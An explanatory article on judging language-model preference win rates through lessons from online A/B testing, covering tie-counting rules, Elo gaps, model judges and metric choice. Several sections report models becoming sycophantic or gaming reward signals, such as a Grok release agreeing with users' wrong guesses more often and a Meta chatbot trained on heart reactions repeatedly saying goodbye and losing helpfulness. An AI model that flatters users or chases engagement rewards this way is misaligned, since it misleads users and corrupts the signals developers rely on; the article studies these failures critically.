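# What online experimentation teaches about trusting human-preference win rates

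## Preference win rates and online experiments

Developers of language models often judge a new model by asking people to compare its answers with those of an older one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model's answer, under a stated rule for counting ties. For example, in the first two weeks of November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of its traffic to early builds of Grok 4.1, a new version of its chatbot, and collected blind verdicts on pairs of answers. Later that month, it released Grok 4.1 to all users of its website and apps. Its announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), reported a win rate of 64.78% against the previous production model.

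A number like this bears on whether to replace the model that everyone uses. xAI did not say how much weight it gave the figure in its own decision, how many comparisons it collected, how it treated ties, or how far chance could have moved the result. Even small mistakes can have large effects when a model has many users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, noted in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that small improvements to its default model make a big difference because hundreds of millions of people use it.

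For about two decades, web companies have tested changes to search pages, shops and news sites in randomised experiments on their users, and they have learned many ways an apparent gain can mislead. Most of those lessons also apply to claims that people prefer one language model to another.

### Post-training and human preference

A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large body of writing. This pretraining enables it to continue a passage plausibly, but not necessarily to answer a question well. Post-training then turns it into an assistant.

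OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) Engineers first fine-tune the model to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. OpenAI wants them to cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

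A program can check some qualities of an answer, such as whether code passes its tests, but it cannot check in the same way whether a reply to someone whose cat has died strikes the right tone. xAI calls rewards for qualities such as style and personality "non-verifiable". Developers use human preferences to judge these qualities. People cannot rate every answer in a long training run, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer and use its scores. For Grok 4.1, xAI used strong reasoning models as reward models.

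OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as a reward signal in training, and it also counts them among the measures in its experiments before a release. The overlap is reasonable, since a product that people dislike is a poor product, but it weakens the test. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training will push the model towards flattery, and the flattery will look like progress in an experiment that counts thumbs. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well with test users but turned out to be sycophantic.

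### Three sources of preference numbers

Paid raters are the most controllable source, because whoever pays them can choose the people, the prompts and the instructions, and can ask the raters to check facts before they decide. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, runs a leaderboard on which people judge models without seeing their names. Prolific's *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* reports that three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family entered in 27th, 36th and 38th place out of 54. Prolific estimated their win rates against the older GPT-5.2 Chat at 43%, 36% and 33%. We can't tell from these win rates whether the newer models gave worse answers or had a manner that these raters liked less.

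Public arenas draw their votes from volunteers. A visitor to LMArena, the best known of them, types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a similar, smaller site, where visitors choose between unlabelled answers from two OpenAI models over several rounds and then learn which model they favoured. LMArena converts its votes into ratings on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 led the best model from any other company by 31 points and called this a "commanding margin". By the usual Elo formula, a 31-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−31/400)), or about 54%. Visitors bring a wide range of prompts, but many come to compare models rather than to finish work of their own.

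Live users do have work to finish, and they judge a model in the setting that the developer cares about. Companies log their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their return visits and their choices in side-by-side comparisons, in which one person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, which announced the new default model for the company's free and Pro plans, reports the preferences of early users. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they preferred the new model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, roughly 70% of the time, and to Opus 4.5, Anthropic's smartest model a few months earlier, 59% of the time. They said that the new model read the surrounding code before changing it and less often claimed success falsely. Such reasons make a win rate much easier to interpret, because a programmer can check them.

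### How an A/B test works

A side-by-side vote records which answer a person picks with both on the screen, but it cannot show how people behave after a week with one model. To measure that, companies run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which each live user gets either the existing version (the control) or the new one (the treatment). Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in the main textbook on the practice, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), recommend assigning whole users to a version rather than single page views. A program typically converts each user's identifier into an effectively random number that determines the version, so the same person sees the same version on every visit.

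Correlations in user data can mislead about causes. In the textbook's example from Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software, subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. Similarly, suppose a developer adds a new model to a menu and finds that people who select it give more thumbs-up. The model may be better, or enthusiasts may be both quicker to try new models and more generous with their ratings.

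Random assignment rules out the second explanation. When only a random number decides who gets the new model, both groups contain roughly equal proportions of enthusiasts, heavy users and people with any other trait, including traits nobody measured. The model is then the only systematic difference between the groups, so any difference in their behaviour comes from either the model or chance, and statistical methods can put bounds on the effect of chance.

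Suppose a company gives the old model to 10,000 users and the new one to another 10,000, and counts how many return the following week. In the control group 4,000 return (40.0%), and in the treatment group 4,150 (41.5%). The new model seems to have raised the return rate by 1.5 percentage points. A different random draw would have produced a somewhat different figure, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

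√(0.400 × 0.600 / 10,000 + 0.415 × 0.585 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.1 to 2.9 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if analysts repeatedly calculated such intervals in experiments that met all the assumptions, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This doesn't mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. For a practical reader, the width matters most, because the data fit a gain too small to notice about as well as they fit one nearly twice the estimate.

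If the two models had exactly the same effect on return visits, and every other assumption behind the calculation held, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 1.5 points, in either direction, about 3% of the time. This probability is the p-value, so here p ≈ 0.03. By convention, analysts call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the new model makes no difference, though many people read it that way. The calculation assumes there is no difference, so it can't be used to work out how likely that assumption is. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found misreadings of this sort even among people with advanced statistical training.

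A p-value also depends on every other assumption behind the test. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value can mean that the models differ, but it can also mean that the assignment was faulty or that someone tried a dozen measures and reported the best one. With enough users, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

Power is the probability, calculated before the experiment, that the test will reach significance if the true effect has a given size. If the new model really raises the return rate by 1.5 points, the experiment above has a power of only about 58%, so a company that repeated it would miss the improvement about four times in ten. To reach 80% power, a common target, the company would need about 17,000 users in each group. If the true gain were 0.5 points, it would need about 150,000 in each group, because the required number of users is inversely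 proportional to the square of the effect size, and an effect one third the size takes nine times as many users.

### Why web companies distrust their own results

These sums matter more because most new ideas fail. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, report that about two thirds of the promising ideas their companies built and tested failed to improve the intended measure. In search engines, where earlier teams had already found the easy gains, the share was 80–90%. The engineers were poor at predicting what users would respond to, and they underrated good ideas as well as overrating bad ones. A proposal to lengthen ad headlines on Microsoft's search engine Bing sat in a backlog for more than six months before a developer tried it, and it raised revenue by 12%.

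Gains of that size are very rare. Most effects are tiny, but companies cannot ignore them, because on a site with billions in revenue an unnoticed loss of 0.5% costs tens of millions of dollars. Kohavi and colleagues report that experiments at Bing, Google and LinkedIn therefore commonly include more than a million users. When an effect is much larger than expected, companies usually rerun the experiment with tens of millions of users. This follows Twyman's law, the rule of thumb that a figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

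When an online experiment misleads, the cause is often a fault in the software that runs it. The news site Upworthy tested its headlines on readers for years, and researchers later published an archive of 32,487 of these experiments. Three years after publication, the researchers warned in *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) that a caching problem had probably kept the site from assigning headlines at random for more than six months, which may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Each of those tests would still have produced a winner and a p-value as usual.

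The web companies' failure rates shouldn't be applied to language models unadjusted, because a new model can differ from its predecessor far more than one search page differs from another, and some of the gains are surely large. Still, much of post-training looks like the work that produced those failure rates. OpenAI describes testing many minor changes independently and combining them into a single updated model. Each change seemed promising to somebody, but its true effect on users may well be close to zero.

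The blurb for Kohavi and colleagues' textbook begins, "Getting numbers is easy; getting numbers you can trust is hard." They based the book on their experience at companies that each run more than 20,000 experiments a year.

### Two questions about a preference gain

A win rate can be wrong because too few people voted, because the voters differ from the users, because a fault disrupted the random assignment, or because someone picked the most flattering of several results. Web companies have tested remedies for most of these measurement problems.

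Better statistics help much less in deciding whether a win rate measures something worth improving. The news site TechRepublic, in *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*, took xAI's 64.78% win rate to mean that people had judged the new model to be "more useful, accurate, or engaging" about two times in three. xAI had reported only that people preferred it. Those are three different qualities, and a vote does not show which of them, if any, was the reason for the preference.

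xAI's other results show why the difference counts. In the announcement, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors than an earlier fast model on information-seeking questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a safety document with the same date, has a less welcome result. One of its tests measures sycophancy by asking a factual question and adding a wrong guess, for instance that the remaining element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with the user at a rate of 0.07. For Grok 4.1 the rate was 0.19 in the version that reasons before it answers and 0.23 in the version that does not. On a separate test of lying under pressure, the rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46.

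It is reasonable to suspect that agreeableness won the votes, but this evidence does not prove it. The model card compares Grok 4.1 with Grok 4, while the announcement does not name the "previous production model", and the voters saw preliminary builds. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would narrow the confidence interval around 64.78%, but it would not show why people voted as they did.

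## Working out what a reported win rate measures

The same preference claim can describe very different experiments. "Users preferred the new model 58% of the time" might refer to fifty employees who knew which model was theirs, or to half a million customers who did not. Before checking the statistics, a reader has to establish what somebody counted. Eight questions cover most of it:

1. Which models competed?
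2. Which prompts did they answer?
3. Who judged the answers?
4. Could the judges tell which model wrote which answer?
5. What did the instructions ask the judges to choose?
6. How did the analysts count ties?
7. What was the unit: an answer, a conversation or a user?
8. Who chose the testers?

The company making the claim usually picks both the opponent and the prompts. Almost any new model will beat a weak enough predecessor, and a model tuned for conversation will do well if most of the prompts are small talk.

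The instructions given to raters can change what a win rate measures. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) introduces COALA, a low-compute method for training a model on preferences, and tests it with 107 volunteers. The volunteers picked the most helpful answer to an educational question in one half of the survey and the most positive film review in the other. The paper reports both results as human preference, though a person can identify the most positive review without liking it.

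A win rate may also depend on whether people judge the first answer or the whole conversation. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked with four unlabelled models, one of which was tuned to the participant's own ratings from two years earlier. On the opening answer, the odds of choosing this personalised model over an untuned one were 1.46 to 1, or a win rate of about 59%. After several turns, they were about 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

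### How the tie rule changes the figure

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. Forty prefer B, 30 prefer A, and 30 call it a tie. An analyst can report B's win rate in three ways:

| Rule | Calculation | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as non-wins | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Each tie counts as half a win | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |
| Ties drop out | 40 / 70 | 57% |

Suppose B wins 40% of comparisons, A wins 30%, and the remaining 30% are ties. If only outright wins count, B's win rate is higher than A's, though 40% can look like a loss when reported alone. It would be equally accurate to report that B did at least as well as A in 70% of comparisons.

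The difference between the other two rules grows with the share of ties. Write w, l and t for the shares of wins, losses and ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the preference margin δ (the win rate minus one half) is (w − l)/2. If ties are dropped, it is (w − l)/(2(1 − t)), which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − t). In the example the factor is 1.43, so a margin of 0.05 becomes 0.071. Prolific reports that roughly four in ten votes on task performance in its leaderboard are ties, since many models handle everyday requests competently. At that rate, dropping ties would inflate the margin by two thirds.

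xAI reported a 64.78% win rate for Grok 4.1. If that figure excludes ties, and 40% of all comparisons were ties, counting each tie as half a win would lower it to about 59%.

Both rules pick the same winner, because their margins have the same sign. Counting ties as half-wins makes more sense for a release decision, since users will keep sending prompts on which they can't tell the models apart. Dropping ties is reasonable for learning which model people prefer when they notice a difference. If a developer publishes wins, losses and ties separately, readers can calculate either figure.

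Some tests offer no tie button, so people who see no difference have to pick anyway. If they pick at random, B's result in the example will be close to 55%. If they go by which answer is longer or comes first, their picks will add a bias that looks like a preference.

### What chance alone would produce

A win rate of 50% means an even match only when two answers compete and the analyst splits or drops the ties. Feng and Pilanci report that COALA had a human win rate of 39.1% on the educational questions. In their survey, each person chose one of four answers, all from the same Llama model but each trained with a different method. The other three methods received 28.8%, 16.6% and 15.5%. If people had chosen at random, each method would have received about 25%, so COALA's 39.1% is a clear lead.

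To compare COALA's 39.1% share with an ordinary win rate, we can estimate how it would have done against only DPO, the strongest alternative. If removing the other two answers left the ratio between the remaining shares unchanged, COALA would beat DPO in 39.1/(39.1 + 28.8) ≈ 58% of choices. That assumption may fail when two of the four answers are very similar, because they split votes that would all go to one of them in a two-way contest.

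The same paper includes another win rate that is almost the same number but measures something different. In an automated test, COALA trained on the same educational data scored 38.2% against GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with another OpenAI model as the judge. The researchers excluded ties, so an even match would have scored 50%, and COALA lost more often than it won.

### From a win rate to an Elo gap

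The Elo formula that turns a rating gap into an expected win rate also works in reverse. For a two-way win rate p, the gap D is

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

A win rate of 55% gives a gap of 35 Elo points, 60% gives 70, 70% gives 147, and 80% gives 241. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate equals about 7 Elo points. A 10-point lead on a leaderboard therefore means people would choose the higher-rated model about 51.4% of the time.

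The way ties are counted also affects the rating. In the 40–30–30 example, B leads by 35 points if ties count as half-wins and by 50 if they are dropped. Putting the 40% figure into the formula would instead show B trailing by 70. Half-wins are the natural choice because Arpad Elo devised the scale for chess, where a draw counts as half a win.

Elo ratings also assume that each model has a single overall strength that determines its expected results against every other model. In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.6 won about 70% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 and 59% with Opus 4.5, which puts it 147 Elo points above the first and 63 above the second. Opus 4.5 should then lead Sonnet 4.5 by 84 points and win about 62% of their comparisons. A direct test might well give a different result, because people could prefer Sonnet 4.6 to each older model for a different reason, or different people could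 have made the two sets of comparisons.

### Choosing between two answers and using only one

People shown two answers side by side look for differences and can usually find some. Users in an A/B test see only one version, so they have nothing to compare it with. A model whose paragraphs are slightly better organised might win 60% of side-by-side choices and have no effect on how many users return the following week. Both results would be correct, because people can notice an improvement when they compare answers without it changing what they do.

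If a side-by-side test shows both answers only once they are complete, nobody notices if one model took three times as long. In an A/B test, users of the slow model have to wait, and some may give up.

Side-by-side tests can detect a small preference with far fewer participants than tests in which each person sees only one answer. The same person judges both answers to the same prompt, so differences between people and between prompts mostly cancel out.

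Kirk and colleagues compared what people said with what they did, though not in an A/B test. Participants chatted with all four models in a four-panel window. In 72.3% of cases, the model they rated highest was also the one they said they would pay most for. It was the model they wrote to first, or most, only about 30–39% of the time, when chance would give roughly 25%. One model, trained on the pooled ratings of many people, clearly beat the untuned model in stated preference but received no more attention. This is weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers had told participants to talk to each model long enough to form an opinion, which would even out the number of messages.

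A/B results are typically reported as a change in a rate, such as "positive reactions rose 10%." If users previously gave a thumbs-up to 2% of answers, that increase brings the rate to 2.2%, which is only two more thumbs-ups per thousand answers. No formula can convert this change into a win rate, because nobody compared two answers.

### Auditing real announcements

The table applies the eight questions to the 70% win rate over Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. For contrast, it also applies them to the survey by Feng and Pilanci.

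| Question | Sonnet 4.6 announcement | COALA survey |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 | One Llama model, trained in four ways |
| Prompts | Programming work, not described further | 25 fixed questions in each half |
| Judges | "Users", number not given | 107 people |
| Blind to the model? | Not stated | Yes |
| Instructions | Not stated | Pick the most helpful answer, or the most positive review |
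| Ties | Not stated | One pick from four answers |
| Unit | Not stated; "of the time" could refer to tasks, sessions or people | The person, for the margins of error |
| Choice of testers | Not stated | Volunteers: 50 from a deep learning class, 57 from the technology industry |

The small academic survey is described much more fully, but that doesn't make its result more important. Its volunteers judged short answers to textbook questions, while Anthropic's testers were apparently doing real programming. The full description does let readers find the survey's weak points. Its results on individual questions show how much depends on the prompts. COALA's answer to "What is a sonata?" received 65.4% of the votes, but on the question about the most valuable work of art, DPO's answer won by 39.3% to 30.8%.

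Some of Anthropic's omissions matter more than others. If a third of the comparisons were ties and the company dropped them, counting them as half-wins would reduce 70% to about 63%, still a comfortable lead. It would be more serious if the testers knew which model was new and expected it to be better, because there is no way to calculate how much of the 70% is due to that expectation.

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) gives some idea of who tests its models early. In the days before the release of another model, Opus 4.6, a small group of customers, including Shopify and the legal AI company Harvey, tried it on their hardest problems. They knew what they were testing, and an engineering lead at Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps, compared the occasion to Christmas. Staff at bolt.new, a similar company, sensibly kept their first impressions to themselves for a while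 to avoid biasing one another, but they all still knew the model's name.

Anthropic also uses these customers' criticism to decide which version to ship. That is a good way to find faults, but their approval of the final version then partly reflects how well the company fitted the model to them. The announcement doesn't establish whether the Claude Code users behind the 70% figure were these same customers or different people recruited in another way.

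A claim from June 2026 is stronger on blinding. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, it reported that its scientists had compared the model's molecular biology hypotheses with those of "Opus-class models", without knowing which was which, and had preferred the new model's about 80% of the time. The judges were experts in the subject, but they worked for the developer. Since the opponents were a class of models, the 80% doesn't correspond to an Elo gap over any one of them. A scientist who prefers a hypothesis has found it plausible or interesting, but hasn't shown that it is true. Anthropic has sent several of the hypotheses on for experimental testing, and those results will be better evidence than the scientists' preferences.

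Some claims of improvement come with no stated comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 models the ability to answer with charts, forms and buttons. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the product manager Aarush Selvan said at the press briefing that for many everyday tasks "the most helpful answers aren't just text". He may well be right, but he was stating what the company believes. In such cases, the eight questions can help readers design the missing test.

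Random assignment and blinding are both difficult here. The model decides when to give an interactive answer, so comparing all interactive answers with all plain ones would also compare different prompts. A fair test would take the prompts for which the model chooses an interactive answer and randomly give some users plain text instead. Blinding is hardly possible, because anyone can see which answer has the buttons. Since one stated goal is to make complex topics easier to learn, a quiz a few days later would be more informative than a vote.

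Readers could check some of OpenAI's other 2026 claims more directly. In August, OpenAI described an updated GPT-5.6 Sol as more willing to offer a correction when agreeing with the user wouldn't be useful. A tester can give the model a set of false statements and count the corrections. "Collaboration style", which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists as an area of improvement alongside factuality and coding, is much harder to test because a person or, increasingly, another language model has to judge it.

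### When a model can stand in for human judges

Model judges are fast and cheap, so a developer can run them on every candidate. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), all at Spotify, work out when substituting a model for people gives the right answer. They write about models that simulate users in A/B tests, but most of their reasoning also applies to models that score or compare answers.

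Persson and colleagues need to know how the judge model's responses relate to people's, but the two don't have to match. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10, and in a sample of human ratings, people approve of 50% of the answers scored 6 and 60% of those scored 8. If every answer from the old model scores 6 and every answer from the new one scores 8, the predicted gain in approval is ten percentage points. Persson and colleagues call the translation from scores to human reactions a calibration function. It gives the expected human reaction for each score and each type of user. The estimated effect is the average expected reaction under the new version minus the average under the old one.

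The estimate is correct under two conditions. The first, surrogacy, is that once we know the score and the relevant facts about the user, knowing which version produced the answer doesn't help us predict how people will react. Suppose people approve of only 53% of the new model's answers scored 8, perhaps because they find its jokes tiresome and the judge ignores jokes. The version then affects people in a way that the score doesn't capture, and the prediction will be too high.

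The second condition is comparability, which means the relation between scores and human reactions must be the same where the developer uses the judge as where it collected the human ratings. A calibration based on trivia questions may fail for conversations about grief. It may also fail if the developer later trains a model to score highly with the same judge, since the model can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. The scores must also overlap, because a calibration based only on scores from 4 to 8 provides no evidence about answers that score 10.

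Persson and colleagues tried the method on Upworthy's archive of headline experiments, leaving out the tests with suspect randomisation. In 417 tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. The questions got about 12 fewer clicks per 10,000 views. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged its answers. The model correctly predicted that questions would get fewer clicks, but it predicted a drop of only 4 or 5 per 10,000 views, 39% of the real effect.

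Calibration against human clicks improved the estimates, with the two more flexible methods predicting drops of about 7 and 8 clicks. The paper describes this as closing the gap. The remaining difference could be due to chance, but the best estimates recover only about two thirds of the human effect. They also depended on a large archive of human behaviour, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

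Repeated scoring matters because a language model may give different scores to the same answer. In the paper's simplest case, where the calibration is a straight line, this noise shrinks the estimated effect. If the noise has the same variance as the underlying scores, a single score per answer recovers half of the effect, and the average of ten recovers about 91%. Averaging reduces only random error, so it doesn't correct a model that consistently overrates confident answers.

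A developer can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the calibrated scores match the average human reaction to each version. A mismatch shows that surrogacy fails, but a match is less conclusive because the relation may hold for every earlier change and fail for the next one. Persson and colleagues therefore call an A/B test on model responses "correct only by assumption", and one on people correct by design. Random assignment justifies the comparison when people respond, without any theory of how users think. If a model replaces them, the result depends on a relation between the model and people that the developer can't fully verify without asking people.

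Other evidence suggests that model judges are better at ranking models overall than at predicting individual choices. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's profile. In aggregate, the simulated rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher, though this is less impressive with only four models to rank. Given a participant's real conversations, the simulation identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations, it did so 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When given the real conversations, the simulation also reversed the order of the top two models, which people had placed very close together.

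In post-training, a developer often has several candidates that differ only slightly. The developer can reasonably use a model judge to discard the clearly bad ones, but needs at least a small trial with people to choose among the rest. Persson and colleagues argue that the trial's size should depend on the stakes, in reply to the objection that a large enough trial is just an ordinary A/B test and defeats the purpose of using a judge. A trial is more useful when a wrong release would be costly compared with testing one more user, and when the new version differs more from those on which the developer calibrated the judge.

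## Choosing the main metric and the guardrail metrics

Even a well-run trial with people needs a rule for what counts as success. Web companies set this rule before the experiment and call it the overall evaluation criterion. It can be a single metric, such as revenue per user, or a weighted combination of several. Model developers have an extra reason to choose it carefully, because they often use the same measure, or a similar one, as a reward in training.

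### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

In a 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bug gave some Bing users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Microsoft's long-term goals were to increase Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so by those goals the bug looked like a success.

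People searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

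The experimenters fix the number of users in each group when they divide the traffic, so that number can't measure success. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session should usually go down, because a good search engine gets people to their answer quickly, although the number also goes down when people give up. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back more often. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its evaluation criterion.

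Suppose users average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that worsens search results and raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22, a gain of 10%. If the poor results then drive people away and sessions fall to 9, the total drops to 19.8, below the original 20. A short experiment would record the rise in queries per session but could easily miss the fall in sessions.

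### More messages, or harder ones

Message counts in a chatbot are just as ambiguous. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula may send three messages because the first formula worked and they thought of two more things to ask, or because the first two formulas failed. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to look for signs of failure, such as a rephrased request or a regenerated answer, or ask users whether they finished what they came to do. Return visits are less ambiguous, but people can also return because they have come to depend on the chatbot.

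In a product meant for entertainment, a longer conversation is closer to the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta judged new versions in week-long A/B tests by two measures. "Breadth" is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and "depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged.

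Depth can mislead when reported alone. If 50 of 100 users send 2 messages a week and the other 50 send 20, the average is 11. If a new model drives away half of the light users and changes nothing else, the average among the remaining users rises 27%, to 14, though nobody uses the product more and the total number of messages has fallen. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

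A success rate can fall when a model improves, even though it seems safer than a count. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 100 users of an old model and 100 users of a new one each ask for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. The old model's drafts are mostly generic, so its users tend to make another routine request. The new model's drafts are mostly excellent, which encourages its users to try something harder, such as a message raising a concern about their team's direction.

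In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. Both still succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the old model succeeds on 30% of difficult ones and the new model on 70%. Averaged over the two rounds, the old model's success rate is 86.65% and the new one's is 81.1%, so an A/B test would favour the worse model. More users wouldn't help, because the averages are accurate. The developer needs to report success separately for each kind of task, along with how the mix of tasks changed. Li points out that a model can also raise its average by steering people towards easy requests.

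### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from another Meta team, is the most detailed public account of training on a live reaction and then measuring that same reaction. The reaction was a heart, which people can add to a Meta AI chatbot answer by pressing and holding the answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one.

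The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated with return visits. Among new users, a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They adjusted for a few factors, such as how many prompts people sent on their first day, but the correlations still don't show that an extra heart would cause an extra visit.

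The team then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They used a million conversations and, because hearts are rare, selected enough examples with hearts to make up 10% of the set. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

Next, the team trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3. A third reward, for predicted hearts, had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version. The team then randomly assigned live users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

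| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The main metric improved as intended. For every 100,000 answers, the baseline received about 100 hearts, the moderate version 110 and the aggressive version 128. The p-values were 0.03 for the moderate version and far below 0.01 for the aggressive one, but both are probably too small because the calculation assumes that every prompt is independent. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely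 changed.

Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, according to the paper's summary. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the model's predictions the same but shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. The difference between two scores is more informative. In the standard method for training on paired preferences, which the team used for its helpfulness model, a difference of d corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The two falls, of 0.07 and 0.25 points, therefore correspond to win rates for the baseline of about 52% and 56%. This means, roughly, that the raters whose judgments trained the helpfulness model would have preferred the baseline to the aggressive version 56% of the time, even though users gave the aggressive version 28% more hearts.

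The goodbyes are the best-known result. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, including to a user who was typing gibberish. But even if the "bye" itself doubled the chance of a heart, raising the share of answers containing it from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

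Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a question, such as an offer of further help, about half as often as the baseline. Some users may have welcomed that, but one high-scoring reply among the paper's examples is harder to defend. In it, the model answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

Han and colleagues judged that the moderate version struck a healthy balance. In a weighted sum of the rewards, however, enough hearts can offset any loss of helpfulness, so they propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

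### What a 0.95 correlation validates

Before the live test, Han and colleagues checked their reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and calculated the average predicted chance of a heart. Those averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that the versions had produced in A/B tests. The researchers concluded that the score could help decide which models to release.

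The result supports using the score to predict hearts for models like those ten, though with only ten data points, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The result doesn't validate hearts as a measure of good answers. The researchers found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and they warn that on its own it would mostly capture a positive tone. They recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

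The correlation also does not establish that the score stays accurate once a developer trains on it, because none of the ten earlier models had been optimised directly for hearts. In the later experiment, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while the actual gains were 9.7% and 28%. The score ranked the three versions correctly but overestimated both gains.

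For version 12 of the model built by Meta's character team, the team's reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old one's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, the highest figure of any release. But in the live test, breadth was flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward-model win rate, based on internal traffic, had dropped to 43.7%, which was a warning sign. The model had also started to overuse emojis.

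Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did well. The exact threshold is based on one failure, so other teams would need to check it against their own history before adopting it. It also applies only to win rates judged by a reward model, not by people.

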